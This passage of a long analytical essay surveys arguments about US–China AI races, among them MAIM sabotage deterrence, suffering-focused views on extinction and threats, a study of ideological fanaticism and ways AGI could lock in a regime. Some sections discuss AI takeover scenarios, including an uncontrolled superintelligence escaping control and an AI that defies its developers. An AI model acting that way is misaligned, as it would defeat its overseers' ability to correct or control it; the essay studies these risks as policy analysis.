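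Rehman and colleagues also objected that the threat gives a state little reason to give in, because the state would lose its AI programme either way, by giving it up or through sabotage. This is convincing if giving in means stopping all AI development. But Hendrycks and colleagues want to allow slow, supervised development, so a state that made a bid for dominance could lose a programme it would otherwise have kept.

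Abecassis notes that risk aversion could then help deter a bid. Suppose dominance is worth 100, permitted development 50, a sabotaged programme 25 and rival lock-in 0. The table shows the chance of success a bid needs before a state prefers it to permitted development. It assumes that the rival may win with its own secret project unless the state's bid succeeds first.

| Chance that the rival wins in secret | Linear valuer | Square-root valuer |
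|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 41% |
| 20% | 25% | 28% |
| 50% | 14% | 14% |

If neither side suspects the other, the square-root valuer is harder to tempt into a bid than the other valuer. As suspicion grows, both become willing to attempt bids with a much lower chance of success, and the square-root valuer loses its extra caution. Risk aversion therefore supports the scheme mainly when states can rule out secret projects.

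### Keeping retaliation limited

Even if sabotage worked, a state might be afraid to use it. In 2018 the first Trump administration said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney infer that Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American threats as evidence that vague warnings work, but if those warnings deter attacks on the power grid, they may also deter sabotage of American data centres.

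A missile attack would be even more dangerous. Delaney notes that the United States apparently could not tell in time whether an incoming Chinese long-range missile carried a nuclear warhead. A state that already feared losing its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack might launch them before it knew what the missile carried.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make retaliation less likely by agreeing on an escalation ladder, a sequence of responses that starts with mild ones and gives the other side time to back down. They also want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. These measures might contain a dispute between governments that already talk to each other. They would help less if one government believed it was weeks from permanent defeat, because it would have little time to try mild responses first.

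The RAND critics feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other for ambiguous signs of a breakthrough. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They regard a bid for total dominance as aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They are right that MAIM should be compared with a race that might itself provoke a preventive attack, but they also expect governments to become more accepting of sabotage. That could make an attack based on a false alarm more likely than it is now.

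In early 2026, Mazarr proposed instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while improving their intelligence gathering and keeping up in AI development. Above all, he wants them to protect their AI systems and wider societies so that each country could survive an attack and retaliate. He argues that nuclear peace rested on this ability, and that MAIM reverses the logic by making pre-emptive attack a standing policy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience, without trying to win the race or slow it.

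Mazarr's alternative depends on superintelligence emerging gradually and unevenly, so that no single breakthrough gives one country control of everything. A rival would then be unlikely to gain permanent dominance, and attacking to prevent it would make little sense. But if he is wrong, well-protected data centres would make a bid for dominance harder to stop. Mazarr wrote before the acceleration that Amodei described. That acceleration makes slow progress somewhat less likely, but it is little evidence about whether AI will advance evenly across military and economic tasks.

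### Less lock-in, but how much more war?

Delaney estimates how likely the scheme is to work if China is the state threatening sabotage. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives the scheme about a 25% chance of working. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States does not back down. One commenter doubts that China's ageing leaders would take superintelligence seriously enough to risk war over it. Another is more confident than Delaney that they would at least use covert interference.

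Whether a frightened China should risk sabotaging the American project depends on how likely the United States is to back down. Suppose, with invented figures, that China faces a 50% chance of permanent defeat if it leaves the project alone. If it sabotages the project and the United States backs down, that chance falls to 10%. If the United States keeps going, there is a 25% chance of nuclear war, and if there is no war, the chance of defeat stays at 50%.

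| Chance that the United States backs down | Chance of permanent defeat | Chance of nuclear war | China should use sabotage if war is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21% | 10% | less than 2.9 times as bad as defeat |
| 20% | 32% | 20% | less than 0.9 times as bad as defeat |

A state that considers nuclear war and permanent defeat equally bad should use sabotage in the first case but not in the second. If war is already 5% likely without sabotage, as Hendrycks and Khoja's argument suggests it might be, the limits rise to 5.8 and 1.2, and that state should use sabotage in both. A state that considers defeat much worse than war would use it in both cases even without this background risk. Extreme fear of rival lock-in can therefore make the scheme seem acceptable even in the case where it is most likely to cause a war.

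That fear also makes the United States less likely to back down. MAIM works only if each state fears the other's victory enough to threaten sabotage, yet is willing to abandon its own project when threatened. These attitudes are compatible if backing down means that nobody wins, but they conflict if an American government believes that China will continue after the United States stops. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to attack would also be willing to limit its own AI, but the United States would need some way to check that it had.

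Washington might also refuse because it wants to win. Wildeford and Delaney point out that giving in would preserve the present balance of power and end any chance of using AI to make the world more democratic. Delaney compares a shared future with an American-led one by multiplying the chance of solving alignment in each case by the value of the world that would follow. If a joint slowdown raises that chance from 50% to 80%, the shared future is the better choice when it is worth more than 62.5% of the American-led one, leaving aside the risk of war on the way there.

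The scheme can therefore satisfy a state that most wants to avoid the worst outcome if each country can verify that the other has stopped, because backing down is then safe. Without verification, sabotage may only delay a rival's victory, and the added risk of war is hard to justify to anyone who considers nuclear war about as bad as lock-in. Abecassis proposes that states act much earlier, when a rival starts making too many advanced chips or gathering too much computing power in one place. Inspectors could check such limits more easily than they could spot a dangerous AI model, and neither side would be close to victory when a dispute began. But both countries would have to wait longer for some benefits of advanced AI.

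## Suffering-focused writers on AI races, extinction and threats

Brian Tomasik and Lukas Gloor, who have both written at length about futures in which a cruel regime never ends, oppose AI races and recommend cooperation. Their opposition may seem surprising, because people who care most about preventing suffering have the most to fear from such a regime, and some of them consider human extinction a lesser disaster.

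### Tomasik's case against a race

Tomasik, an essayist on reducing suffering, wrote *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works mainly on preventing s-risks. He expected governments to take control of AI development eventually, because powerful countries' militaries would not leave it in private hands. He also accepted that whoever builds the first AGI can take over the world, the premise that most frightens advocates of racing. But he thought rivalry would make the outcome worse, whoever won.

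Racing governments would neglect safety to improve their odds of winning, as they do in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Hostility would also affect the goals they gave their AI. Tomasik considers coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. Americans in a cold war might refuse to count what Chinese people wanted. He thinks a full process of reflection would probably include Chinese people's wishes in the end, but a cruder method might not.

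Tomasik also feared that governments would overlook the dangers of AI or use it for totalitarian purposes, and he expected international conflict to make both more likely. If he is right, a country that joins an AI race to prevent totalitarian rule could make such rule more likely, either at home or in a rival country.

Tomasik did not consider every effect of a race harmful. Nick Bostrom had warned that competing teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. Tomasik added that they would also not share what they learned about making it more capable, which would slow everyone down, so the overall effect on safety is unclear. He also thought a race between governments could easily be better than one among a dozen private developers, who might find compromise impossible.

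To prevent a race, he recommended better verification, stronger international institutions, more trade and less nationalism. He observed that Americans and Chinese would have no reason to compete if neither cared which government won. His best long-term hope was a world government with a monopoly on military development.

Tomasik was unsure that any of this would work. He quotes Ted Greenwood, who wrote in 1986 that no arms agreement had ever stopped a technological change that the United States wanted and could achieve while the agreement lasted. The legal scholar John McGinnis thought that international institutions could not verify a ban on AI weapons. As more hopeful precedents, Tomasik mentions the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers.

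A friend warned Tomasik that writing about arms races might start one. The philosopher David Chalmers had already discussed the dangers of AI with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They agreed that the American military would not try to prevent AI from being created, because a foreign power would be more likely to create it first. Tomasik decided that open discussion was probably worth the risk, partly because governments that considered the problem decades in advance would have time to negotiate before anyone fell far behind. That reason is much weaker now that the leading developers are only months apart.

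His essay gives good reasons to think that a race causes additional disasters. It is a weaker reply to the view that one side's victory would be far worse than the other's, because he does not estimate how often a treaty would fail and let the worse side win.

### Gloor on extinction and other people's values

In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor concludes that preventing nuclear war or pandemics is an unpromising way to reduce future suffering, and might even increase it, because extinction would stop humanity from spreading through space and creating enormous populations that might suffer.

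But a catastrophe would be an unreliable way to prevent that suffering. Gloor estimates that in about 80% to 93% of cases, a large nuclear or biological disaster would delay space colonisation rather than prevent it, because survivors would eventually rebuild. He thinks their civilisation would more likely than not be worse than ours, though he is not confident.

Gloor also has a moral objection. When one reader suggested that people who care only about suffering should perhaps try to blow up the world, he replied that nobody should sabotage other people's efforts, whatever their values, because there are better ways to pursue one's own aims that also benefit others. He imagined two altruists who both consider creating happiness a tenth as important as reducing suffering, but disagree about how good the future will be. If sabotage were acceptable, they could wreck each other's work despite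 having identical values. He also writes in his essay that morality includes respect for other people's goals as well as compassion, and that people with downside-focused views "should not increase extinction risks".

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, give similar advice for cases where reducing the risk of extinction would increase s-risks, or the reverse. They say people with different values should look for measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other, rather than fight over which matters more. Gloor's examples include designing AI that people can correct after they notice a mistake. He thinks careful, cooperative AI development without arms races would be exceptionally good from every moral perspective.

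He also suggests first building a limited AI that prevents arms races, and deciding later which human values to give AI. However, such an AI would have to be powerful. Unless the rivals shared control of it, each might see the other's version as a bid for dominance.

Gloor's rule against sabotage is for altruists who have different priorities but mostly agree that suffering is bad. A government whose rival wants to torment its enemies has fewer ways to benefit both sides. Even so, risking everyone's extinction to stop that rival would endanger billions of people in other countries, most of whom would probably refuse the risk.

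### The strongest case for dominance

Some futures may be worse than extinction. Sotala and Gloor compare this to illness, citing a study in which most severely ill hospital patients rated conditions such as depending on a feeding tube as worse than death. They score a mostly happy life at +1, a mostly unhappy one at −1 and never existing at 0. On this scale, a regime under which 90% of people live happily and the rest unhappily is much better than extinction. But someone who scores an unhappy life at −10 would rank the regime slightly below extinction.

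80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* likewise allows that a truly perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction, or possibly worse. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. A regime that spread through space could therefore cause more suffering than has occurred in all of history, even if it mistreated only a tiny fraction of its subjects.

Someone who accepts this ranking might take a large risk of extinction to make a cruel regime less likely, as in the third footrace illustration. They would only need their own side to build a world without such cruelty, even if it was not a good world.

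They may also object to a settlement that never breaks down. Someone with a strongly concave valuation considers half the future nearly as good as all of it. But if suffering counts in proportion to its amount, giving a cruel regime half the future causes half as much suffering as giving it everything. Leaving aside the other dangers of a race, a 40% chance of losing everything would then mean less expected suffering than a guaranteed even split. For people with these values, the terms of a settlement matter as much as whether it lasts, and they would want it to protect people on both sides of the border.

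Such protection might take few resources. In a Forethought essay on bargains, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if the lives of digital minds are easy to improve, a minority that cares about them can offer the majority something in return for doing it. A rival that causes suffering only through indifference might accept such an offer, but one that wants its enemies to suffer might refuse.

### "Alignment to Evil" and the replies

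Some people have openly wondered whether extinction would be better than risking authoritarian rule. Tetraspace did so in *Alignment to Evil* (2026), which considers what would happen if governments shut down research on superintelligence. The governments could use the time to create a project able to solve alignment, but an authoritarian might seize it and make AI serve him alone, resulting in a dystopia instead of extinction.

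An authoritarian might fail to solve alignment because he punishes people who bring bad news, and the problem is too difficult to solve that way. Stalin promoted the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose false theories damaged Soviet farming, but he also hired physicists who built him an atomic bomb. Tetraspace worries that competent people might help an authoritarian solve alignment because they fear that someone less able would otherwise do the work and get everyone killed.

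Tetraspace does not end up endorsing extinction, and gives practical reasons for putting off the decision. Tetraspace argues that a shutdown needs the Chinese Communist Party's agreement, which a demand for "no authoritarians" would put out of reach, and that there is nothing to win yet, because research on its present course will kill everyone, whichever side is ahead. Tetraspace is also uneasy about deciding the fate of so many other people. Even someone drawn to this ranking can therefore conclude that rivals should stop together first and argue later about who governs.

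One reader replied that an authoritarian with even a slight interest in other people's well-being could use superintelligence to give them excellent lives while giving up almost nothing himself. Another answered that a slight interest in their suffering could matter just as much. Tetraspace had been startled that a tenth of people reportedly said they wanted to create a hell, but a third reader suspected that some of them chose the strangest answer as a joke.

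*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, another essay from 2026, argues at greater length against racing to beat an aligned Chinese AI. Its author would much rather have someone win than no one. Dictators have friends, families and a sense of beauty, and they commit many of their worst acts to stay in power, so a ruler whose position was completely secure would have less reason to commit them. He might torture an enemy for ever, but to outweigh the good in a huge civilisation he would have to create vast numbers of new victims, which the author thinks few people would want to do.

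In the discussion below the essay, the author is at least 90% confident that this reasoning holds for Putin. That may not reassure someone with downside-focused values, because a 90% chance of a good future and a 10% chance of a terrible one is worse than extinction for anyone who considers the terrible future more than nine times as bad as the good one is good. One commenter considers Putin's control of AGI worse than extinction, because some people enjoy terrorising others for its own sake.

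The argument also assumes that a ruler would reflect on his values and learn from what he discovered. A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* expects the worst suffering to come from fanatics and malevolent people, and thinks rulers who only want conquest are more open to compromise.

### Would losing control be a quiet end?

The case for risking extinction depends on the assumption that a failed race would leave nobody to suffer. Gloor estimates that a nuclear war would usually leave survivors, whose descendants could start another race. A superintelligence that escaped control might kill every human and then spread through space.

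Gloor describes several ways in which such an AI could cause suffering without valuing it. It might build vast numbers of robots and simpler programs to help it reach its goals, and some of them might be able to feel pain. It might run detailed simulations of evolution for research that contain suffering creatures. If several AIs fought for control, they might threaten or harm one another's creations. Nobody knows whether digital minds can suffer, but Gloor argues that even a 5% chance that they can matters because there could be so many of them. He expects a future under uncontrolled AI to contain enormous amounts of both happiness and suffering.

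A hurried attempt to make AI safe could have worse results than no attempt. An AI with random goals might have little use for conscious minds, whereas one with slightly wrong human values might create huge numbers of them and treat them badly. For example, an AI told to create as many happy minds as possible, but given an incorrect description of happiness, might fill the universe with miserable ones. Because of these near misses, Gloor thinks alignment work that pays little attention to the worst failures is roughly neutral or slightly good for reducing suffering, while work that concentrates on avoiding them is very good. A race would make that work harder.

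Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* also warns that AI which follows human intentions is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent s-risks. A malevolent owner could order an obedient AI to cause suffering. The guide recommends research into how AI systems can avoid destructive conflicts, along with cooperation and better security at AI laboratories. It describes the worst s-risks as much less likely than human extinction, so they are a weak reason to race unless the rival is unusually likely to cause them.

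It is still unclear whether humans or uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering. Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) left the question open. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) leans towards the view that AI takeover would be less bad. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, whereas developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour. People who seize power are also more likely than most to be sadistic or vengeful. A very capable AI might be better at avoiding disastrous mistakes, including in how it handles threats.

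These judgments are tentative. *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* warns that future AI will learn mostly from automated tasks that reward productivity, with less training in kindness. An AI that takes over will also have defied its developers, so their efforts to give it good values may have failed too. One commenter on the LessWrong version thought the same arguments made human takeover seem better on average, but was very uncertain.

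If the note is right that a human victor is a greater danger than losing control of AI, then racing looks less risky, because losing control is less frightening. But there is also less reason to race, because the prospect of nobody on one's own side winning is less frightening too.

Racing can be the worse policy even if losing control of AI would be much less bad than a rival's lock-in. In the footrace example, settlement was better at every level of aversion to suffering if losing control was at least a sixth as bad as rival lock-in. If a tenth of possible rival regimes would cause terrible suffering, and one in fifty uncontrolled AIs would cause the same amount, losing control would be a fifth as bad on average. Settlement would then be better, provided that a race carried the same high risk of losing control as in the example.

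### Threats in a shared future

A settlement can last forever and still lead to terrible suffering. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Bob, who cares about animals, and Alice, who does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat, and if he agrees, he loses resources he could have used for good. Either way, Bob will probably consider the world worse than if Alice had never existed, whereas after an ordinary trade both would have considered it better.

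People who are horrified by suffering are easy to extort, because an extortionist only has to threaten to cause it. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

A few executed threats could do great damage. Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of the future's resources go to good purposes and 1% to executed threats. If one unit of bad cancels 50 units of good, about half the value disappears, and if it cancels 100, the future is worse than nothing. Gloor suggests that a view becomes downside-focused when it counts extreme suffering roughly 100 times as much as the greatest happiness, or perhaps 1,000 times.

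MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether trade and compromise would lead to a mostly great future, meaning one that achieves most of the value it could have. They consider bounded views, on which value has an upper limit, and unbounded views, on which it has none. They also consider the case where executed threats take up a small but meaningful share of resources.

| How the view values the future | With executed threats | Without them |
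|---|---|---|
| Bounded; bads subtracted from goods, with similar weight | Mostly great future likely | Likely |
| Bounded; bads subtracted from goods, with much greater weight | Unlikely | Likely |
| Goods and bads counted separately, with similar limits | Worth zero at most | Likely |
| Goods and bads counted separately, with no limit on bads or a much larger one | Probably worse than nothing | Likely |
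| Unbounded; bads and goods have similar weight | Uncertain | Unlikely |
| Unbounded; bads have much greater weight | Unlikely | Unlikely |

People with unbounded views do badly even without threats because they want nearly all the resources for their own purposes. Trade helps them only if the same resources can also satisfy others. People with bounded views, like the group content with the Milky Way, are easier to satisfy.

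A shared future is not always safe even for the concave valuer, who seemed to have the best reason to compromise. If they count goods and bads separately, a few threats that are carried out can cancel out everything good.

The footrace examples assigned a fixed value to a settlement that held, so they ignored the possibility of threats. Someone who fears threats has to lower that value. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that threats could even make a future of trade and compromise worse than extinction.

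Some suffering-focused writers recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even if this requires great sacrifices, but they are not sure that all parties would accept a legal system that prevented threats, or that it would last. Superintelligence might help rivals trust each other's promises by making contracts impossible to break, but it could also make threats more believable. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore need to forbid extortion as well as secret AI projects, and each side would need a way to punish the other's violations without causing the suffering it wanted to prevent.

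Few people have written publicly about the problem, partly because describing threats may encourage people to make them. The figures above show how much damage threats could do, but there is little evidence of how often they would occur. Powerful parties might carry out very few threats if everyone expected them to fail.

### Would one ruler be safer?

A power that controlled everything would have no human rival to extort it, which is the best suffering-focused argument for preferring dominance even to a stable settlement. That power could still face threats from uncontrolled AIs or alien civilisations, which Gloor also considers, and factions within the ruling state might threaten one another.

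Dominance would also make the amount of suffering depend on the ruler's character. Suppose that in a divided world there is a 20% chance that carrying out threats will use 1% of all resources, or 0.2% on average. If a cruel sole ruler would devote 10% of resources to making people suffer, having one ruler would be safer only if the chance of such cruelty were below 2%.

A race is a poor way to find a ruler with such a low chance of cruelty. The winner may be whoever was most willing to endanger everyone else, and Katzke and Futerman warn that a domestic takeover could follow a national victory. Forethought's note on takeovers offers one reason for hope, which is that a ruler with total power and plenty of resources has less practical need to harm anyone. But that would not restrain a ruler who enjoyed cruelty.

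MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against seeking personal power, but their main calculation does not apply well to governments. They imagine someone with a billionth of the world's power who increases it a hundredfold. Even if nobody else shares this person's values, the future gains only about a millionth of the value it would have if they controlled everything. A great power that might win control of the whole future has far more to gain.

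MacAskill and Moorhouse's doubts about whether people's values converge are a bigger problem for an advocate of dominance. If nearly everyone would agree after enough reflection, a rival's victory would be less frightening, provided its rulers were willing to reflect. If hardly anyone would agree, a government's own leaders might also create a future that its citizens considered worthless. Dominance makes most sense if compatriots would come to agree but foreigners would not. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that kind of pattern less plausible than the other two. A suffering-focused person could answer that they don't need agreement about the best future, only rulers who won't torture people, and that governments already differ greatly in that respect.

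World government by agreement might avoid both extortion between states and rule by a single victor, which is partly why Tomasik hoped for it. But the economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2008), saw a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. He warned that turning to world government to prevent other catastrophes could make this outcome more likely.

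The danger depends partly on how much power such a government would have. Tomasik quotes the physicist Mark Gubrud, who wanted countries to agree on common laws and inspections while keeping their own local laws and customs. Under that arrangement, no single ruler would control everyone's daily life. But an authority able to stop a great power from carrying out threats would need considerable force, and its members would have to prevent anyone from seizing it.

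## Which rival victories would last and cause great suffering: the study of ideological fanaticism

Suffering-focused people have the strongest reason to fear a rival's victory if the victor would be extremely cruel and impossible to remove. In February 2026, David Althaus and colleagues published *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a study of the people they think most likely to be that cruel. Other writers have examined how AI could make a regime permanent.

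Althaus and colleagues define fanaticism by three traits. Fanatics are absolutely certain about facts and morals, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win, including brutal violence. Each trait comes in degrees, and the most dangerous fanatics are extreme in all three. A Nazi who remained open to evidence might change his mind, and someone who hates an enemy but rejects violence will do much less harm.

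The study focuses on fanaticism rather than totalitarianism because fanaticism concerns what people want, while totalitarianism is a system of government. Hitler, Lenin and Mao held fanatical views years before they took power, and then built totalitarian states to act on those views. Someone who controlled a superintelligent AI might be able to act on such views without a state.

### The worst atrocities since 1800

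Althaus and colleagues judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten deadliest atrocities since 1800, meaning it was at least one of the few most important causes. The exceptions are King Leopold's rule in the Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed, and the First World War, which they attribute mainly to competition between states. They count 116 atrocities that each killed more than 100,000 people. Together these killed 266 million people, 181 million of them in the ten deadliest.

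They include only intentional mass killing, because they expect a ruler's intentions to matter more as technology reduces accidental harm. This excludes the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million people, and famines in British India that killed 25 to 30 million. They include the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s because evidence suggests that Stalin deliberately made it worse. They also split the Second World War into three entries. Adjusting for world population would probably have put the Napoleonic Wars in the top ten and reduced the count from eight to seven.

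The main finding probably holds despite these choices, since Nazi Germany, Stalin, Mao and the Taiping Rebellion in China account for a large share of the deaths on any reasonable count. But knowing that most of the worst killers were fanatics does not tell us how likely a given government is to commit an atrocity, since most governments that repress their citizens never kill on that scale. The study also leaves out factory farming, which it calls arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time. A victor could likewise cause vast suffering through indifference, without hating anyone.

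One commenter blames unequal power more than ideology, arguing that the Mongols and European colonisers committed enormous atrocities because they were so much stronger than their victims. A co-author of the study replied that American power was at its height from about 1990 to 2015, a period with few wars between states and few mass atrocities. But that period included the Rwandan genocide, and the United States had far less control over other countries than a decisive strategic advantage would bring.

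This disagreement affects the case for racing. Dominance by a tolerant democracy might be fairly safe if fanaticism is the main danger. But if the main danger is unequal power, dominance is risky whoever has it, because the ruling power's values may change when nobody else is strong enough to resist.

### Who would create a hell?

To find out how common extreme vindictiveness is, Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They analysed only the 1,084 who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly, gave a valid age and did not badly contradict themselves about how many people deserved happiness and how many deserved pain.

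One question was whether, if hell did not exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". To count as "consistent and concerning", respondents had to agree, choose "forever" when asked separately how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and say that at least 1% of humanity deserved such pain for ever. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11% to 14% of respondents met all three conditions, as did 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The figures were somewhat lower for two similar questions about creating a system to make deserving people suffer for ever.

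The results are less alarming than they look. The questions were abstract, and people paid for each online survey may click through quickly. In Pakistan, 51% of respondents agreed that people should create hell, but only 25% both agreed and chose "forever", and 10.5% met all three conditions. Only 13% of the original Pakistani sample had passed the screening.

Differences between countries are even less reliable, because the researchers recruited British and American respondents through a website called Prolific and those in the other four countries through another called Positly. The two sites attract different people. Among Americans, 39% of those on Prolific were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% of those on Positly.

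The survey suggests that the wish for endless punishment extends beyond a few sadists. Althaus and colleagues worry that a powerful AI could make acting on that wish as easy as answering a question. But an American leader might hold it too, and the survey is poor evidence that Chinese leaders are more likely to, because leaders are not a random sample of their citizens and hardly any respondent had ever had to decide anyone's punishment.

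### Bargaining with fanatics

A settlement with fanatics would be harder to reach and more likely to fail. Althaus and colleagues discuss five common causes of war and argue that fanaticism worsens four of them. Fanatics overestimate their chances of winning. They refuse to compromise over anything they consider sacred. They tend to set up autocracies, whose leaders suffer little from war. Their opponents have little reason to trust their promises. The fifth cause, each side's uncertainty about the other's strength and resolve, has less to do with fanaticism.

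Fanatics' threats are easier to believe than their promises. A fanatic who thinks you deserve to die can credibly threaten to kill you, but will struggle to convince you that he'll protect you if you help him. Stalin signed a non-aggression pact with Hitler in 1939, and Germany invaded the Soviet Union less than two years later.

The risk of breakdown is therefore probably much higher with a fanatical rival than with one that mainly wants security and wealth. Extortion is also a greater danger. A government that knew its rival was fanatical would have a better case for racing than any of the formal models imply. But even fanatics sometimes keep agreements while it suits them, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that ideological enemies can cooperate to limit nuclear weapons.

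A successful settlement could also leave fanatics in control of part of the world forever. Althaus and colleagues think fanatics are more likely to disappear than to take over the world, but they consider a permanent division between fanatics and others plausible. Forecasters on the site Metaculus estimated a 74% chance by January 2026 that several powers would share control after transformative AI arrives, up from about 50% in 2024. Fanatics who held only 1% of the universe that humans could reach could still cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

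Outsiders might be unable or unwilling to stop fanatical regimes. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its ability to inflict enormous damage helps deter other countries from intervening. Voters might also consider intervention a form of colonialism, or not care enough about distant people or digital minds to support it. Still, Althaus and colleagues do not want to destroy such regimes regardless of the consequences, because trying could itself cause a war.

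### What the study recommends

Some of the study's recommendations would strengthen democracies against their rivals, and others would reduce rivalry. Althaus and colleagues want governments to control access to computing power, protect AI models from theft and keep important data centres out of autocracies. They also want democracies to attract skilled immigrants and grow faster. But because the United States is already the most powerful country, they think protecting its democratic institutions may do more good than making it even stronger.

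They also recommend international cooperation, partly because conflict between great powers helps fanatics. War makes governments less careful about whom they arm, and defeat creates resentments that extremists can use. By their own rough count, more than 70% of major revolutions between 1900 and 2010 happened during great-power conflicts or as a direct result of them. A country losing an AI race might also share its technology with fanatical allies out of desperation or spite.

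That last danger matters because the most fanatical governments have almost no chance of winning the race themselves. Althaus and colleagues consider only three authoritarian states clearly fanatical: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, which produce about 0.5% of the world's economic output between them. These states are more likely to steal powerful AI or be given it than to build it. Racing China could therefore make fanatics more likely to get it.

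The paper acknowledges that cooperation can also go wrong. Ending restrictions on chip sales to China would be cooperative, but the United States might lose a decisive advantage as a result. The paper says any lasting settlement should ideally include a universal law against deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. It does not settle how anyone would enforce such a law between star systems, or against a power that had agreed to it only to gain time.

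### How past tyrannies ended

*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists invasion, revolt and a gradual change in values among the causes that ended past totalitarian regimes. North Korea's regime has lasted since 1948, but most others were much shorter-lived. In Econlib's *What the Future* (2005), Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes are inherently short-lived or whether their short lives were a lucky accident that future rulers could learn to prevent.

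Caplan thought totalitarian regimes ended mainly through succession. Mao's successor Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began to introduce markets. While freer countries exist, a totalitarian regime's future leaders will probably learn about them and may lose faith in their own system. Popular revolt has mattered less. Althaus and colleagues point out that Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and that foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge.

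If Caplan is right, a totalitarian regime is more likely to last if it rules the whole world, because its future leaders would have no freer country to compare it with. A settlement that left several independent powers would preserve that comparison.

### How AI could make a regime last

In "AGI and Lock-in", Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe a way to remove the problem of succession. MacAskill summarises the paper in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant power would write a constitution and train an AGI to enforce it. It would give this AGI control over the police and armed forces, or build all police and military robots to obey the constitution. It would store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single attack could destroy them all. As the AGI learned and changed, the original version could check whether it still had the same goals.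 MacAskill compares this to asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton in person what the American constitution means.

MacAskill adds other ways for values to survive. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A ruler could also design new people, or digital minds, to support the regime. The rulers of such a regime would need little surveillance, because they would know that nobody wanted to rebel. People might even alter their own minds so that they could never doubt their religion or party.

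Outside shocks might also become rarer. A civilisation that had already discovered nearly every useful technology would face fewer surprises, and defence might become so much easier than attack that no other power could invade. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that a country with a temporary lead could also seize resources elsewhere in the solar system, multiply its energy supply a billionfold and outgrow its rivals without attacking them. An agreement that covered only AI would not prevent this.

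A regime would not need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill suggests that rulers who were secure for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. If the chance of collapse is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, the regime has about an 81% chance of never collapsing. If the chance stays at 10% in every period, the regime has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or more than 10,000 years.

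Several of these steps may fail. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* describes lock-in as a weak point in its author's argument about the importance of this century, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill accepts that past periods when defence was easier than attack eventually ended, and that a dictator might reflect or give up power. Nobody has built an AI that can enforce a constitution for even a year.

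The regime would also need an AI that stayed loyal as it became more capable. An argument for racing is therefore inconsistent if it assumes that AI would obey a Chinese dictator perfectly but that American AI would be too unpredictable to enforce a treaty.

MacAskill thinks the same methods could enforce treaties. Two countries could build all their military and police AIs to obey an agreement, and inspect each other's systems to verify this. Researchers would need to understand how AI works much better than they do now. But if AI could make a rival's rule permanent, it could probably also make a settlement much less likely to break down. A settlement would be most at risk before that technology existed, when either side could still cheat and win.

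MacAskill's concept of lock-in also covers more than regimes that never change. If the United States or China became dominant, its government might later change almost beyond recognition, but its early choices could still affect the far future. So who wins matters even if the winning regime is unlikely to last forever. But this lasting influence does not make the victory irreversible, and a society that can still change may one day stop being cruel.

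### How cruel would the feared rival be?

Althaus and colleagues do not consider China's government truly fanatical. They describe it as pragmatic and technocratic, and note that it lacks the religious fanaticism behind some of their worst scenarios. They guess that 5% to 25% of Communist Party members are true believers and that most of the rest are careerists. They also think China's territorial ambitions may be limited, although they are not sure the country would stop after achieving them.

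There are reasons for more concern. The Chinese government is hostile to democracy and enforces ideological conformity. Althaus and colleagues think an authoritarian state can become totalitarian fairly easily, since it already has the means of central control. Amodei fears that the Chinese Communist Party might use AI to make its repression permanent and extend it abroad. A future Chinese leader might also be far more cruel than the current ones, and if an AI enforced that leader's wishes, colleagues and officials could no longer act as a restraint.

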